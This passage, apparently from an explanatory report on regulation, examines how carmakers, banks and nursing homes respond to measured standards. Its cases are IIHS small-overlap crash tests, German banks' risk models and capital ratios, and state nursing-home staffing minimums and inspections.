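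IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). In the table, "intrusion" is how far the crash pushed parts of the car into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
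| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

The Rogue and the RAV4 visibly had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side. Some asymmetry is natural, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Nobody had tested the passenger sides before the redesigns, so the results don't show that passengers became less safe.

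Results from an older IIHS test make the influence of testing clearer. In that test, 40 per cent of the car's front hits the barrier. IIHS ran it on the passenger (right) side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run similar tests on the right side, where their drivers sit, so companies selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so companies had no similar reason from foreign tests to strengthen both sides against that type of crash.

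Ford's F-150 pickup showed a similar pattern between versions of one model. In 2015 Ford reinforced the version with four full doors, which rated good, but not the one with a smaller rear cab, which rated marginal. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the version that made up 83 per cent of retail sales. IIHS responded by testing two versions of each large pickup. Consumer Reports noted that the smaller-cab F-150 rated good the following year, after Ford added the missing parts.

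IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that ten cars in the first group rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. These were different models from the SUVs tested in 2016, so the two sets of results are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Pickups took longer to improve. Of the 11 that IIHS had rated when Automotive World reported on them, five were marginal and one was poor. But by 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

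The improvement also shows up in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight, and driver age and sex. Drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12 per cent less likely to die than those in vehicles rated poor. The true benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger, because the researchers could not separate them from other frontal crashes. IIHS was assessing its own programme, but the result suggests that carmakers aiming at this test had to make the car stronger, at least on the side that hit the barrier.

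Carmakers thus went well beyond the law for a rating they could legally have ignored. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 and roof strength in 2009, and IIHS (2025) notes that the federal government later adopted similar requirements for both.

IIHS has had to keep extending its tests as it finds weaknesses elsewhere in the car. In 2022 it added a back-seat dummy to its 40 per cent test. In one round of the updated test, three of the four large pickups rated poor and the fourth marginal. Both of its awards now require a good result in that test. By March 2026, 63 models had qualified for an award, up from 48 a year earlier, according to IIHS (2026).

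## Bank capital: meeting the ratio while carrying more risk

Large banks do some of the measuring that determines whether they comply, whereas someone else runs a carmaker's emissions test. The law sets a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, weighted by risk, and since 2007 many large banks have estimated that risk with their own models. In Germany the models predicted too few defaults, so banks met the ratio with less capital than regulators had intended. Most banks hold more capital than the law requires, but some set that margin by reference to the requirement.

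### How the ratio works

A bank's assets are mainly the loans it has made. It funds them mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is the money shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. The bank never has to repay capital, so losses fall on it first. A bank with loans of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8 can lose 7 on its loans and still repay its debts, but a loss of 9 would make it insolvent.

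Shareholders often prefer a bank to hold less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return. A profit of 1 is a return of 12.5 per cent on capital of 8, but 25 per cent on capital of 4. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue also mean that other people bear part of the losses if the bank fails.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed a minimum for banks that operate across borders:

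capital ÷ (the sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%.

The first version of the Basel rules gave company loans a weight of 100 per cent and ordinary mortgages 50 per cent (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021, *Taking uncertainty seriously*). All company loans counted the same, so a bank had a reason to keep the riskiest ones, which paid the most interest. The second version, Basel II, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default and put the estimate into a formula that produced the weight.

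Suppose a bank has assets of 100, all weighted at 100 per cent, and must hold capital of 8. If its own model halves the average weight, its risk-weighted assets fall to 50 and it needs only 4. If it then holds only 4, its assets rise from 12.5 to 25 times its capital, and a loss of 4 per cent of its assets would wipe out that capital, but it still reports a ratio of 8 per cent. The reform has worked as intended if the loans really are half as risky as the old weights implied, but if the model understates their risk, the bank has become more fragile with no change in its reported ratio.

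### German banks and their own models

When Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could keep fixed weights or apply to use models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the Journal of Finance in 2022) compared the two approaches using the German central bank's register of large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose models, but they included the largest and made about half of the loans.

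Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so the same bank could have some company loans on a model and others still on fixed weights. The bank estimated the chance of default for all of them, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for loans on a model. The table shows averages for these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans still on fixed weights | Loans on the bank's model |
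|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actually defaulted | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 62% | 49% |
| Loss first recorded | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Predictions for loans on the models were too low in all five years. The abstract of an earlier version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The financial crisis does not fully explain the shortfall, because the same banks' predictions for loans on fixed weights were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The difference in losses also grew with time, and final loss rates were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher on the modelled portfolios.

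The two sets of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. A model set the capital required for one loan, and fixed weights set it for the other. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

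The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated risk of a very safe borrower reduces the capital requirement much more than the same cut for a risky one. In the quarter of loans they rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, but 0.53 per cent did. In the quarter they rated riskiest, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for the unsecured part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, higher.

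The problem lay in new lending. Among loans whose capital requirements were set by the models, those made in the year after the reform had a larger shortfall than those made in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans on fixed weights showed no such difference. Banks do not seem to have lowered their risk estimates for old loans once a model applied to them, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Supervisors had approved the models based on their past performance, but the models performed worse once capital depended on the results.

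The banks charged higher interest on the modelled loans, even to the same company, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, and they examined the models one at a time, which made a consistent bias hard to detect. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that the banks may have taken on misjudged loans innocently, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business.

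This is strong evidence that banks targeted the capital ratio itself. The study does not establish whether the reform did more harm than good. The 45 banks expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, and some borrowers presumably benefited.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far banks can reduce their required capital by using models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure under fixed weights. The bank in the example would then need capital of at least 5.8 instead of 4.

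### When the minimum rises suddenly

Banks can also adjust the capital side of the ratio. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to reach a ratio of 9 per cent by June 2012, up from a previous minimum of 5 per cent. In each country it started with the largest bank and added the next largest until the chosen banks covered half of the national market. A bank large enough to be chosen in a small country might have been too small in Germany, so researchers could compare the chosen banks with banks of similar size that were not chosen.

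In *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, Mosk (2018) finds that banks chosen to face a higher requirement raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison group. Capital grew by 19 per cent in both groups. The chosen banks raised their ratios more because they cut risk-weighted assets, mainly by lending less to companies and households. Investment grew by 6 percentage points less at companies that had relied heavily on these banks than at other companies. Mosk suggests that regulators should demand a fixed amount of new capital instead of a higher ratio, as the United States did in 2009, because a bank cannot meet that demand by shrinking.

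*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) found that some of the reported capital was also doubtful. Before calculating its ratio, a bank must deduct items that would do little to absorb losses, such as goodwill (the premium it paid for other companies it bought). From 2010 to 2012 the average chosen bank's ratio rose by 2.02 percentage points, of which 0.80 came from smaller deductions, 0.61 from lower risk-weighted assets and 0.60 from more shareholders' equity.

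National authorities helped banks raise their ratios. Some governments, for example, turned tax assets that banks would have had to deduct from capital into guaranteed tax credits that did not have to be deducted. The cost of insuring against default moved no differently for the chosen banks than for the rest, which suggests that investors were unimpressed. The two analyses use different statistical methods and differ on how much of the improvement came from added capital. Mosk reports that the chosen banks added no more capital than the comparison group, while in the later study shareholders' equity accounts for a little under a third of the rise in their ratios.

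### Risk weights or simple leverage

If banks can influence the risk weights, regulators could instead use the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. In the earlier example, the leverage ratio falls from 8 to 4 per cent when the model halves the weights, a fall that does not show up in the risk-weighted ratio.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested whether risk-weighted capital ratios or leverage ratios would have given better warning of the 2008 crisis. Their sample was about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of those 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

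The result reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggested that risk weights may work better for simple banks. They also suggested that the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning because American banks already had to meet a minimum for it, which gave them a reason to choose riskier assets.

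Aikman and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bank of England, later repeated the exercise with 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage ratio of 4.15 per cent best separated the failures from the survivors. This threshold, which the researchers chose with hindsight, flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed but also 35 per cent of those that survived. The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio did only about half as well on their scoring.

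They also note that the 2006 ratios still used the fixed weights of the first Basel agreement, so the comparison is evidence against those weights and does not directly test banks' own models. They examined the models separately, in a simulation based on corporate bond defaults since 1920. It shows that a model can leave a bank short of capital even when the bank is not trying to reduce its requirement. When the simulated bank estimated risk from the previous five years, its losses exceeded its required capital ten times as often as the rule intended, because a few calm years made loans look safe. With about 20 years of data, the model performed as designed.

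Defenders of risk weights reply that under a leverage ratio, a bank needs as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan. If leverage were the only rule, a bank could swap its safest assets for its riskiest without needing more capital. The American bank Wachovia had a leverage ratio of 5.6 per cent before the crisis, well within the safe range, but large holdings of subprime mortgages helped to bring it down. The Swiss bank UBS, which also needed rescuing, had a ratio of only 1.7 per cent.

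Aikman and colleagues also found that leverage predicted failure less well among the large American banks in their sample, which were subject to a leverage rule, than among the other banks. They suggest that how well a measure predicts failure may depend on whether regulators enforce it. If so, leverage predicted failure so well in 2008 partly because most large banks had no reason to manage it.

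Regulators now generally use both ratios. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) describes the leverage ratio as protection against errors in the risk weights. Average risk weights at British banks have fallen, and the Bank sees some evidence that their lending has become safer. But it notes growth in complex and opaque lending, where errors in the weights are harder to spot.

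### Good ratios at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023, had looked strong on both measures. At the end of 2022, its parent company's best-quality capital was about 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets, compared with the required 7 per cent. Its leverage ratio was about 8 per cent, twice the minimum.

The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds. These have risk weights of zero or 20 per cent because the issuers are very unlikely to default, but their market value falls when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a loss almost as large as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules kept that loss out of both ratios. Depositors later became alarmed and withdrew $42 billion in a day.

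The failure shows that a good ratio can mean little when it omits the main risk. It is weaker evidence that supervisors treated the ratios as proof of safety. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become. But it also found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, so supervisors knew of many problems and did not make the bank fix them in time.

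### Capital above the minimum

Banks generally hold more capital than required, as Silicon Valley Bank did, rather than clustering at the minimum. According to Bloomberg's *ECB Lowers Capital Bar for Banks After Strength in Stress Test* (2025), the European Central Bank wanted the banks it supervises to have an average capital ratio of 11.3 per cent in 2025, and in June they had 16.1 per cent. Part of the gap could come from the risk weights, though. If a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and its model cuts the average risk weight from 100 to 50 per cent, its reported ratio rises from 8 to 16 per cent with no added capital.

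The rules also give banks a reason to hold more capital than required. On top of the minimum, regulators require buffers that a bank is supposed to draw on in bad times, but a bank that does so faces automatic limits on dividends. The Bank of England believes that obstacles to using the buffers are one reason banks hold substantially more capital than it requires, and it wants to remove the automatic limits.

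Some banks openly set their capital target as the requirement plus a fixed amount. Citi (2025) keeps an "internal management buffer" of one percentage point. Barclays chose a target one percentage point above the level at which limits on payouts begin, Risk.net reported in *Barclays to shrink capital buffer*. These banks still base their targets on the legal requirement, as do sewage works that keep a safety margin.

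If banks in general behave this way, they should hold less capital when regulators lower the requirement. Recent cuts in Europe provide little evidence so far, because they were probably too small to make a bank change its plans. Commerzbank, for example, kept its target of 13.5 per cent after one part of its requirement fell by 0.1 percentage points, RTTNews reported.

The American cuts were larger. Each big bank must hold a stress capital buffer, which depends on how much it would lose in a recession simulated by the Federal Reserve. *US banks tread carefully after record stress buffer cuts*, published by Risk.net, examined 21 banks. The buffer fell for 10 of them in October 2025, but their actual ratios fell only modestly in the following three months. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) estimated that by the first quarter of 2026 American banks had used 0.68 of the one percentage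 point of relief, and that their total assets had grown by $1.1 trillion in six months. That looks like a delayed response to the cut, but banks may have had other reasons to expand. A better test would follow the ten banks for longer and compare them with the eleven whose buffers did not fall.

Citi's target tracked its requirement more visibly. The requirement was due to fall from 12.1 to 11.6 per cent, so the usual one-point margin would have lowered the target from 13.1 to 12.6 per cent. Citi chose 12.8 per cent instead. Risk.net's *Citi first to adopt Fed’s two-year SCB average in capital target* explains that the bank based this figure on a proposed rule that would average two years of stress-test results. Its requirement would have been slightly higher under that rule.

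## Nursing-home staffing: what happens when the minimum moves

American states have introduced, raised and lowered legal minimums for nursing-home staffing, so researchers can follow the same homes before and after a change. When a state raises its minimum, homes below it hire more staff, mostly in lower-paid roles. Some well-staffed homes seem to level down by cutting staff, but on average they stay well above the minimum. When Florida lowered its minimum, staffing fell, although a labour shortage probably explains part of this.

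### How the law counts care

States usually set the minimum in hours per resident day, which is the number of hours a home's nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. A home with 100 residents and a minimum of 3.5 must provide 350 hours of nursing a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 15 people on duty at any time, or one for every seven residents. Hours per resident day is an average, so it doesn't show how much care any one resident gets.

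Staffing hours come from registered nurses, who have the most training, licensed practical nurses, who have less, and nursing assistants, who have the least and do most of the daily care. Bowblis, an economist who has written several of the main studies, explains the federal rules in *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* (2022). A home must have a nurse on duty at all times and a registered nurse for eight hours a day. Beyond that, the rules require "sufficient" staff but set no number.

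Many states have added a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, counted 29 states with a minimum below 3.5 hours, six with 3.5 or more and 15 with none. According to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, actual staffing averaged 3.76 hours nationally in 2022, but a tenth of homes provided less than 2.79 and another tenth more than 4.88.

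### Homes below the new minimum

Poorly staffed homes increase staffing when the minimum rises, though often not by much. *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care* (Park, 2007) covers about 15,000 homes from 1998 to 2001, when 16 states made major changes to their standards. Nonprofit homes that needed more staff to comply added about 12 minutes of staff time per resident day. For-profit homes in the same position added only two minutes, and they made up about four-fifths of the low-staffed group. Park and Stearns (2009) also found small increases at homes below or close to the new standard.

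Bowblis's own national study, published in 2011, covered 1999 to 2004. According to a summary by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that represents patients, higher minimums raised total staffing, especially at homes that relied heavily on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

California and Ohio made larger changes. In 2000 California raised its minimum to 3.2 hours and stopped letting homes count each hour of a registered or practical nurse's time as two. In 2002 Ohio raised its minimum from 1.6 to 2.75. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2014) found that these changes raised total nursing hours by 5 per cent on average. The data ran from 1996 to 2006 and included homes in states without such minimums, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Many Ohio homes seem to have met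 the new minimum already. The state set aside $13 million to help homes comply, but only 19 applied, and the state spent about $1 million.

In 2018 California raised its minimum for total staffing again, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours, and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for nursing assistants. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California with neighbouring states that had not changed their rules. Total staffing rose by 0.18 hours, or 4.8 per cent. Most of the increase came from nursing assistants, whose hours rose by 0.15, or 6.5 per cent.

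Those percentages imply that the average Californian home already provided about 3.8 hours in total, well above the new minimum, but only about 2.3 hours from assistants. Many homes therefore probably hired to meet the assistant minimum, and average assistant hours rose to nearly 2.5, just above that minimum. In 2019 about 90 per cent of homes met the total minimum, but only about 70 per cent met the assistant minimum.

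Rachel Werner and three colleagues studied nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states over 14 years and published the results in Health Affairs in March 2026. Half of the states had no staffing minimum in that period. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Werner directs, reports that minimums raised staffing, mainly among practical nurses and assistants, without causing the closures that nursing-home companies have long predicted. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000. Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. Homes may have taken more patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, which is more profitable for them, and states may have raised their Medicaid payments.

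### Homes already above it

Average staffing can rise even if the best-staffed homes are cutting back. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) provides the most direct test of this because it covers two states that previously had no minimum for total nursing hours. New Mexico adopted a minimum of 2.5 hours in August 2000, and Vermont adopted one of 3.0 hours in December 2001. Both states gave short notice, so homes had little time to adjust in advance.

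Bowblis and Ghattas sorted 104 homes by their average staffing over the previous two and a half years. Homes at the new minimum or up to 10 per cent above it had no need to change, so they served as the comparison group. The last column of the table adds the estimated change to the starting point.

| Staffing before the rule | Homes | Hours above or below the minimum, before | Change relative to the comparison group | Approximate position afterwards |
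|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 42 | −0.2 | +0.31 | +0.1 |
| Up to 10% above (comparison group) | 21 | Slightly above | – | Slightly above |
| More than 10% above | 41 | +0.9 | −0.30 | +0.6 |

The best-staffed homes cut staffing by about 18 minutes per resident day, a third of their margin. This almost cancelled out the gain at the worst-staffed homes. Staffing in the comparison group did not change significantly, so the average across all 104 homes probably barely changed. The result resembles the earlier five-firm example, in which the leaders drop and the laggards rise.

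The evidence for the fall is weaker than it appears in the table. Bowblis and Ghattas also compared these homes with homes in Nebraska, Rhode Island, Utah and upstate New York, where the rules had not changed. Relative to those homes, the best-staffed homes cut staffing by 0.21 hours and the low-staffed homes raised it by 0.38 hours, but neither change was statistically significant.

Sorting homes by past staffing can also make staffing at the best-staffed homes appear to fall when it didn't. Homes reported their staffing only about once a year, at inspection time. A home that happened to report unusually high figures before the rule would land in the top group and then appear to cut staffing, even if the rule had no effect on it, while a home with unusually low figures would appear to improve. Bowblis and Ghattas got similar results with several ways of sorting the homes, but all of them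 relied on past staffing. Their comparison with other states doesn't solve the problem, because it pools all the homes there. A better test would check whether staffing also fell at the best-staffed homes in those states.

Other studies found smaller or narrower falls in staffing. In Park's data, for-profit homes already above the new minimum cut about three minutes per resident day, a result of borderline statistical significance, and nonprofit homes did not change. According to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's summary of Chen and Grabowski, the quarter of homes with the most staff in California and Ohio kept their nurses but cut assistants' hours. Only about a quarter of Californian homes had reached 3.2 hours in 1999, so the top quarter there was roughly the group that already complied.

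Bowblis later summarised the research as showing that staffing at most homes will "converge towards slightly above the minimum". That is a fair description of the 63 homes in New Mexico and Vermont that began below the minimum or just above it, although 21 of them were already just above it. The other 41 homes moved closer to the minimum but on average still provided about 36 minutes more than it required. None of these studies found the best-staffed homes adding staff to stay ahead, although Ronnen's model would predict that they do.

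Even a real fall would not prove that managers had adopted the minimum as their target. Park mentions that possibility but also suggests that when many low-staffed homes hire at once, wages may rise, and homes with plenty of staff may then economise. A 1998 change in how Medicare paid nursing homes also put pressure on them to employ fewer professional nurses. In New Mexico and Vermont, the best-staffed homes reduced their use of agency nurses, which would fit any of these explanations.

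### Staff who do not count

Under a minimum for total nursing hours, an hour from an assistant counts as much as an hour from a registered nurse, and nothing counts from the support staff who clean, cook and run activities. Chen and Grabowski found that homes in California and Ohio responded by raising the ratio of assistants to professional nurses and cutting the hours of support staff.

California made assistants a more attractive way to meet the minimum when it stopped counting each nurse's hour as two. Suppose a registered nurse costs twice as much per hour as an assistant. Under the old rule, complying cost the same with either. Once every hour counted as one, complying with assistants cost half as much as complying with nurses.

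Homes served the measure by adding the hours that counted toward the minimum and cutting back on those that didn't. The best-staffed homes cut support staff the most, even though they had the least need to hire nurses, so the cuts weren't simply a way to pay for more nurses.

Homes do not always replace nurses with assistants. Bowblis and Ghattas found that low-staffed homes in New Mexico cut registered nurses' time by about four minutes per resident day, while those in Vermont increased it by about six. Both estimates are only weakly significant, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

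In states that set separate minimums for each shift, homes moved staff from days to nights and weekends. This could be an improvement for residents, because Arkansas and Delaware had varied their standards by time of day after complaints that evenings and nights were especially short-staffed.

Residents seem to have benefited from higher minimums, but the benefits differ from study to study. Park found fewer citations from inspectors and less use of physical restraints, but no clear change in health outcomes such as pressure sores. In California and Ohio, the share of homes with a severe citation fell by 60 per cent, although the average number of citations rose from 7.9 to 8.6. After California's 2018 change, 3 of 13 quality measures improved, but two of the three passed only a loose statistical test that about one measure in ten would pass by chance.

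An extra few minutes of nursing per resident may be too little to show up in health records. When Park estimated the effect of nursing hours themselves, more hours did reduce new cases of pressure sores. Contrary to what Bowblis and Ghattas expected, staffing cuts at the best-staffed homes in New Mexico and Vermont did no visible harm. Relative to the comparison group, these homes used restraints less after the rule than before, and fewer of their residents developed contractures, a stiffening that comes from lying or sitting too long in one position.

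### Florida lowers its minimum

If nursing homes set their staffing by the minimum, they should cut staff when the state lowers it. In April 2022, Florida lowered its minimum for nursing assistants from 2.5 hours of care per resident day to 2.0, according to the Florida Senate's summary of the legislation, *CS/CS/HB 1239* (2022). The law kept the required total at 3.6 hours and the minimum for nurses at 1.0, but allowed homes to fill the remaining 0.6 hours with other staff, such as people who help residents eat.

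*Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) found that average care fell from 3.93 hours in April 2021 to 3.60 in October 2022, and assistants' time fell from 2.55 to 2.33 hours. In April 2021, the average home was only three minutes above the old minimum for assistants' time. By October 2022, six months after the change, it was below the old minimum but still 20 minutes above the new one.

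These dates may overstate the law's effect, because two-thirds of the period came before it. *An AARP Overview of Direct Care Staffing and Related Policies in Florida* (2023), a Florida Policy Exchange Center on Aging policy brief that Peterson co-wrote, reports that hours were already falling and then dropped noticeably after the law passed. About 400,000 American nursing-home workers left their jobs between January 2020 and January 2022. *Examination of Staffing Shortages at US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* also found that hours per resident fell at the homes it studied between January 2020 and September 2022.

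The brief's figures for each type of staff help to separate the law from the shortage.

| Hours per resident day in Florida | April 2021 | October 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistants | 2.55 | 2.33 | −9% |
| Registered nurses | 0.52 | 0.45 | −13% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1% |
| Non-nursing staff who count since 2022 | 0.82 | 0.75 | −9% |

Florida did not change its minimum for nurses, yet registered nurses' time fell proportionally more than assistants' time. The total time provided by therapists, social workers and other non-nursing staff also fell, even though the new law had given homes a reason to employ more of them. A labour shortage would explain both falls better than the law. But practical nurses' time held steady. Practical nurses cost less than registered nurses and count equally towards the minimum for nurses, so homes short of money or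 applicants had reason to keep them.

Later data make the law look more important. Medical Xpress (2024) reported an analysis of payroll records in which only one Florida home in 20 was below the new minimum, but four in five would have failed the old one. Some of those four in five might have fallen below the old minimum even if it had stayed in force, because homes do not always comply. In another state the article covers, officials had cited more than 400 of about 600 homes for understaffing. Still, it seems unlikely that four-fifths of Florida's homes would have let staffing fall so far if that had remained illegal.

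Unplanned hospital admissions among Florida's long-stay residents also rose by 20 per cent, and emergency visits by 30 per cent, between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Other measures improved, including urinary infections and the use of antipsychotic drugs. WUSF's *AARP Florida ties rise in nursing home hospitalizations to reduced nurse staffing* (2024) reported that the Florida Health Care Association, an industry group, blamed the state of the workforce after the pandemic rather than the law. Neither Peterson and Jester nor the policy brief reports a comparison with states that had the same worker shortage but kept their minimums. Without one, nobody can say how much of the fall in staffing the law caused.

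Missouri had gone further and abolished its staffing ratio in the 1990s or soon after. For *State Experiences with Minimum Nursing Staff Ratios for Nursing Facilities*, Tilly, Black and colleagues (2003) interviewed officials, nursing-home representatives and residents' advocates there. Most agreed that neither staffing nor quality had changed. This is opinion rather than measurement, but it is plausible if most Missouri homes were already well above the ratio. Florida's average home, by contrast, was barely above its minimum for nursing assistants.

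### What counts as sufficient

A numerical minimum can also change what people accept as enough staff. Because the federal rules give no number, homes often rely on the "community standard of care", a negligence-law concept that means whatever is usual locally. Bowblis argues that a state minimum often becomes that standard. California's regulations nearly equate the two, since they require homes to employ "sufficient nursing staff" to provide at least 3.5 hours.

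If courts and inspectors reason this way, they are treating compliance as proof. When Florida's legislators lowered the state minimum, they guarded against this in the same law by barring nursing homes from using compliance with the minimum as evidence that they met certain federal rules.

Some of the people Tilly and colleagues interviewed in Missouri thought it had become easier to cite homes for poor staffing once the ratio was gone, because inspectors could apply the federal test of sufficiency instead. People in other states said a numerical minimum made it easier. Neither group had data on how inspectors decided.

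### The federal minimum that never took effect

In 2024 the Biden administration adopted the first national minimum, 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident day. *Exploring the Relationship Between Nursing Staff and Family Members’ Appraisal* reports that at least 0.55 of those hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from nursing assistants. A home therefore could not comply simply by hiring more of the cheapest staff. The rule did not cover support staff.

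For many homes, these separate minimums would have mattered more than the total. In October 2022, the average Florida home provided enough total hours but would have missed the registered-nurse minimum by six minutes and the assistant minimum by seven.

Industry groups sued as soon as the administration finalised the rule. In 2025 Congress delayed it by ten years, and the Trump administration then repealed it before it took effect. Werner had formally opposed the repeal, and her team projected that the rule could save about 13,000 lives a year. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, has introduced a bill to restore national minimums and require a registered nurse on site at all hours, but Penn LDI expects strong opposition from the industry and Republicans.

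## Nursing-home inspection: following the procedure and losing the purpose

Regulators can count nursing hours, but inspectors have to judge most of what the law requires of a nursing home, such as whether residents are well fed, free of pain and treated with dignity. The fullest study of these inspections found that homes and inspectors in three countries often completed the required procedures with little benefit to residents. It also argued that inspections were less consistent under a thousand detailed rules than under 31 broad standards, but the evidence for this is weaker. Payroll records have since shown that American homes add staff for inspections and then return to normal levels.

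### The study and its central idea

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) draws on about twenty years of research in the United States, England and Australia. The researchers and their colleagues watched all or much of 157 inspections (52 in the United States, 69 in Australia and 36 in England). In the United States they worked in 26 states and interviewed 162 inspectors on the job. They also sat in on residents' committees and staff meetings to plan residents' care.

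The best numbers come from Australia. Researchers interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 randomly chosen homes, with a response rate of 96 per cent, and followed up two years later, after the homes had been inspected again. At another 50 homes, nurses working for the researchers rated compliance at the same time as the government's inspectors but independently of them, which directly tested whether the ratings were consistent.

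The idea of ritualism comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who classified people by whether they accept a society's goals and whether they accept the approved means of reaching them. A nursing home that accepts both conforms, and one that accepts the goal but uses its own means innovates. Some of the worst homes had given up on both. A ritualistic home keeps up the approved means but has lost sight of the goal. Its paperwork can look just like that of a home that conforms, so a regulator who relies on paperwork will struggle to tell them apart.

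Braithwaite and colleagues also borrow from Michael Power, an accounting scholar whose book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes auditing as a "ritual of comfort". In nursing homes, each level reassures the one above it. Care assistants fill in records for nurses, nurses for managers and managers for inspectors, whose reports allow the head of the agency to reassure politicians. Everyone involved in this reporting can be satisfied even if the residents are not getting the care the records describe.

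### What ritualism looks like

The study lists ten overlapping types of ritualism. The table gives examples of six.

| Type | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Write a rule instead of solving the problem | After a scandal over medication errors, politicians require more paperwork but fund no extra inspection time |
| Documentation | Get the records right and the care wrong | An Australian home wrote care plans for 105 residents between a Friday inspection and one expected on Monday |
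| Protocol | Follow a set procedure even when it gives a worse answer | A New York inspector watched staff treat a pressure sore and saw that the care was poor; evaluators counted this as an error because the procedure called only for reading the chart |
| Objectivity | Prefer an objective measure to a more useful subjective one | Homes record the temperature of the food, which reveals little about whether residents like it |
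| Random sampling | Pick residents at random instead of following up signs of trouble | Four American nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample |
| Participatory | Hold consultations that change nothing | Members of an Australian residents' committee sat silent in meetings and complained to the president afterwards |

In one American home, both staff and inspectors followed procedures without pursuing their purpose. After the regulator required the home to put goals in residents' care plans, staff chose goals that were easy to meet. One resident was to keep food out of a purse three days a week, and another was to control "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day. Nobody had filled in any medication sheets for a month, and many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning. The inspectors thought the home should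 probably close, but a lawyer had recently made things difficult for them over another home, and they took only weak action.

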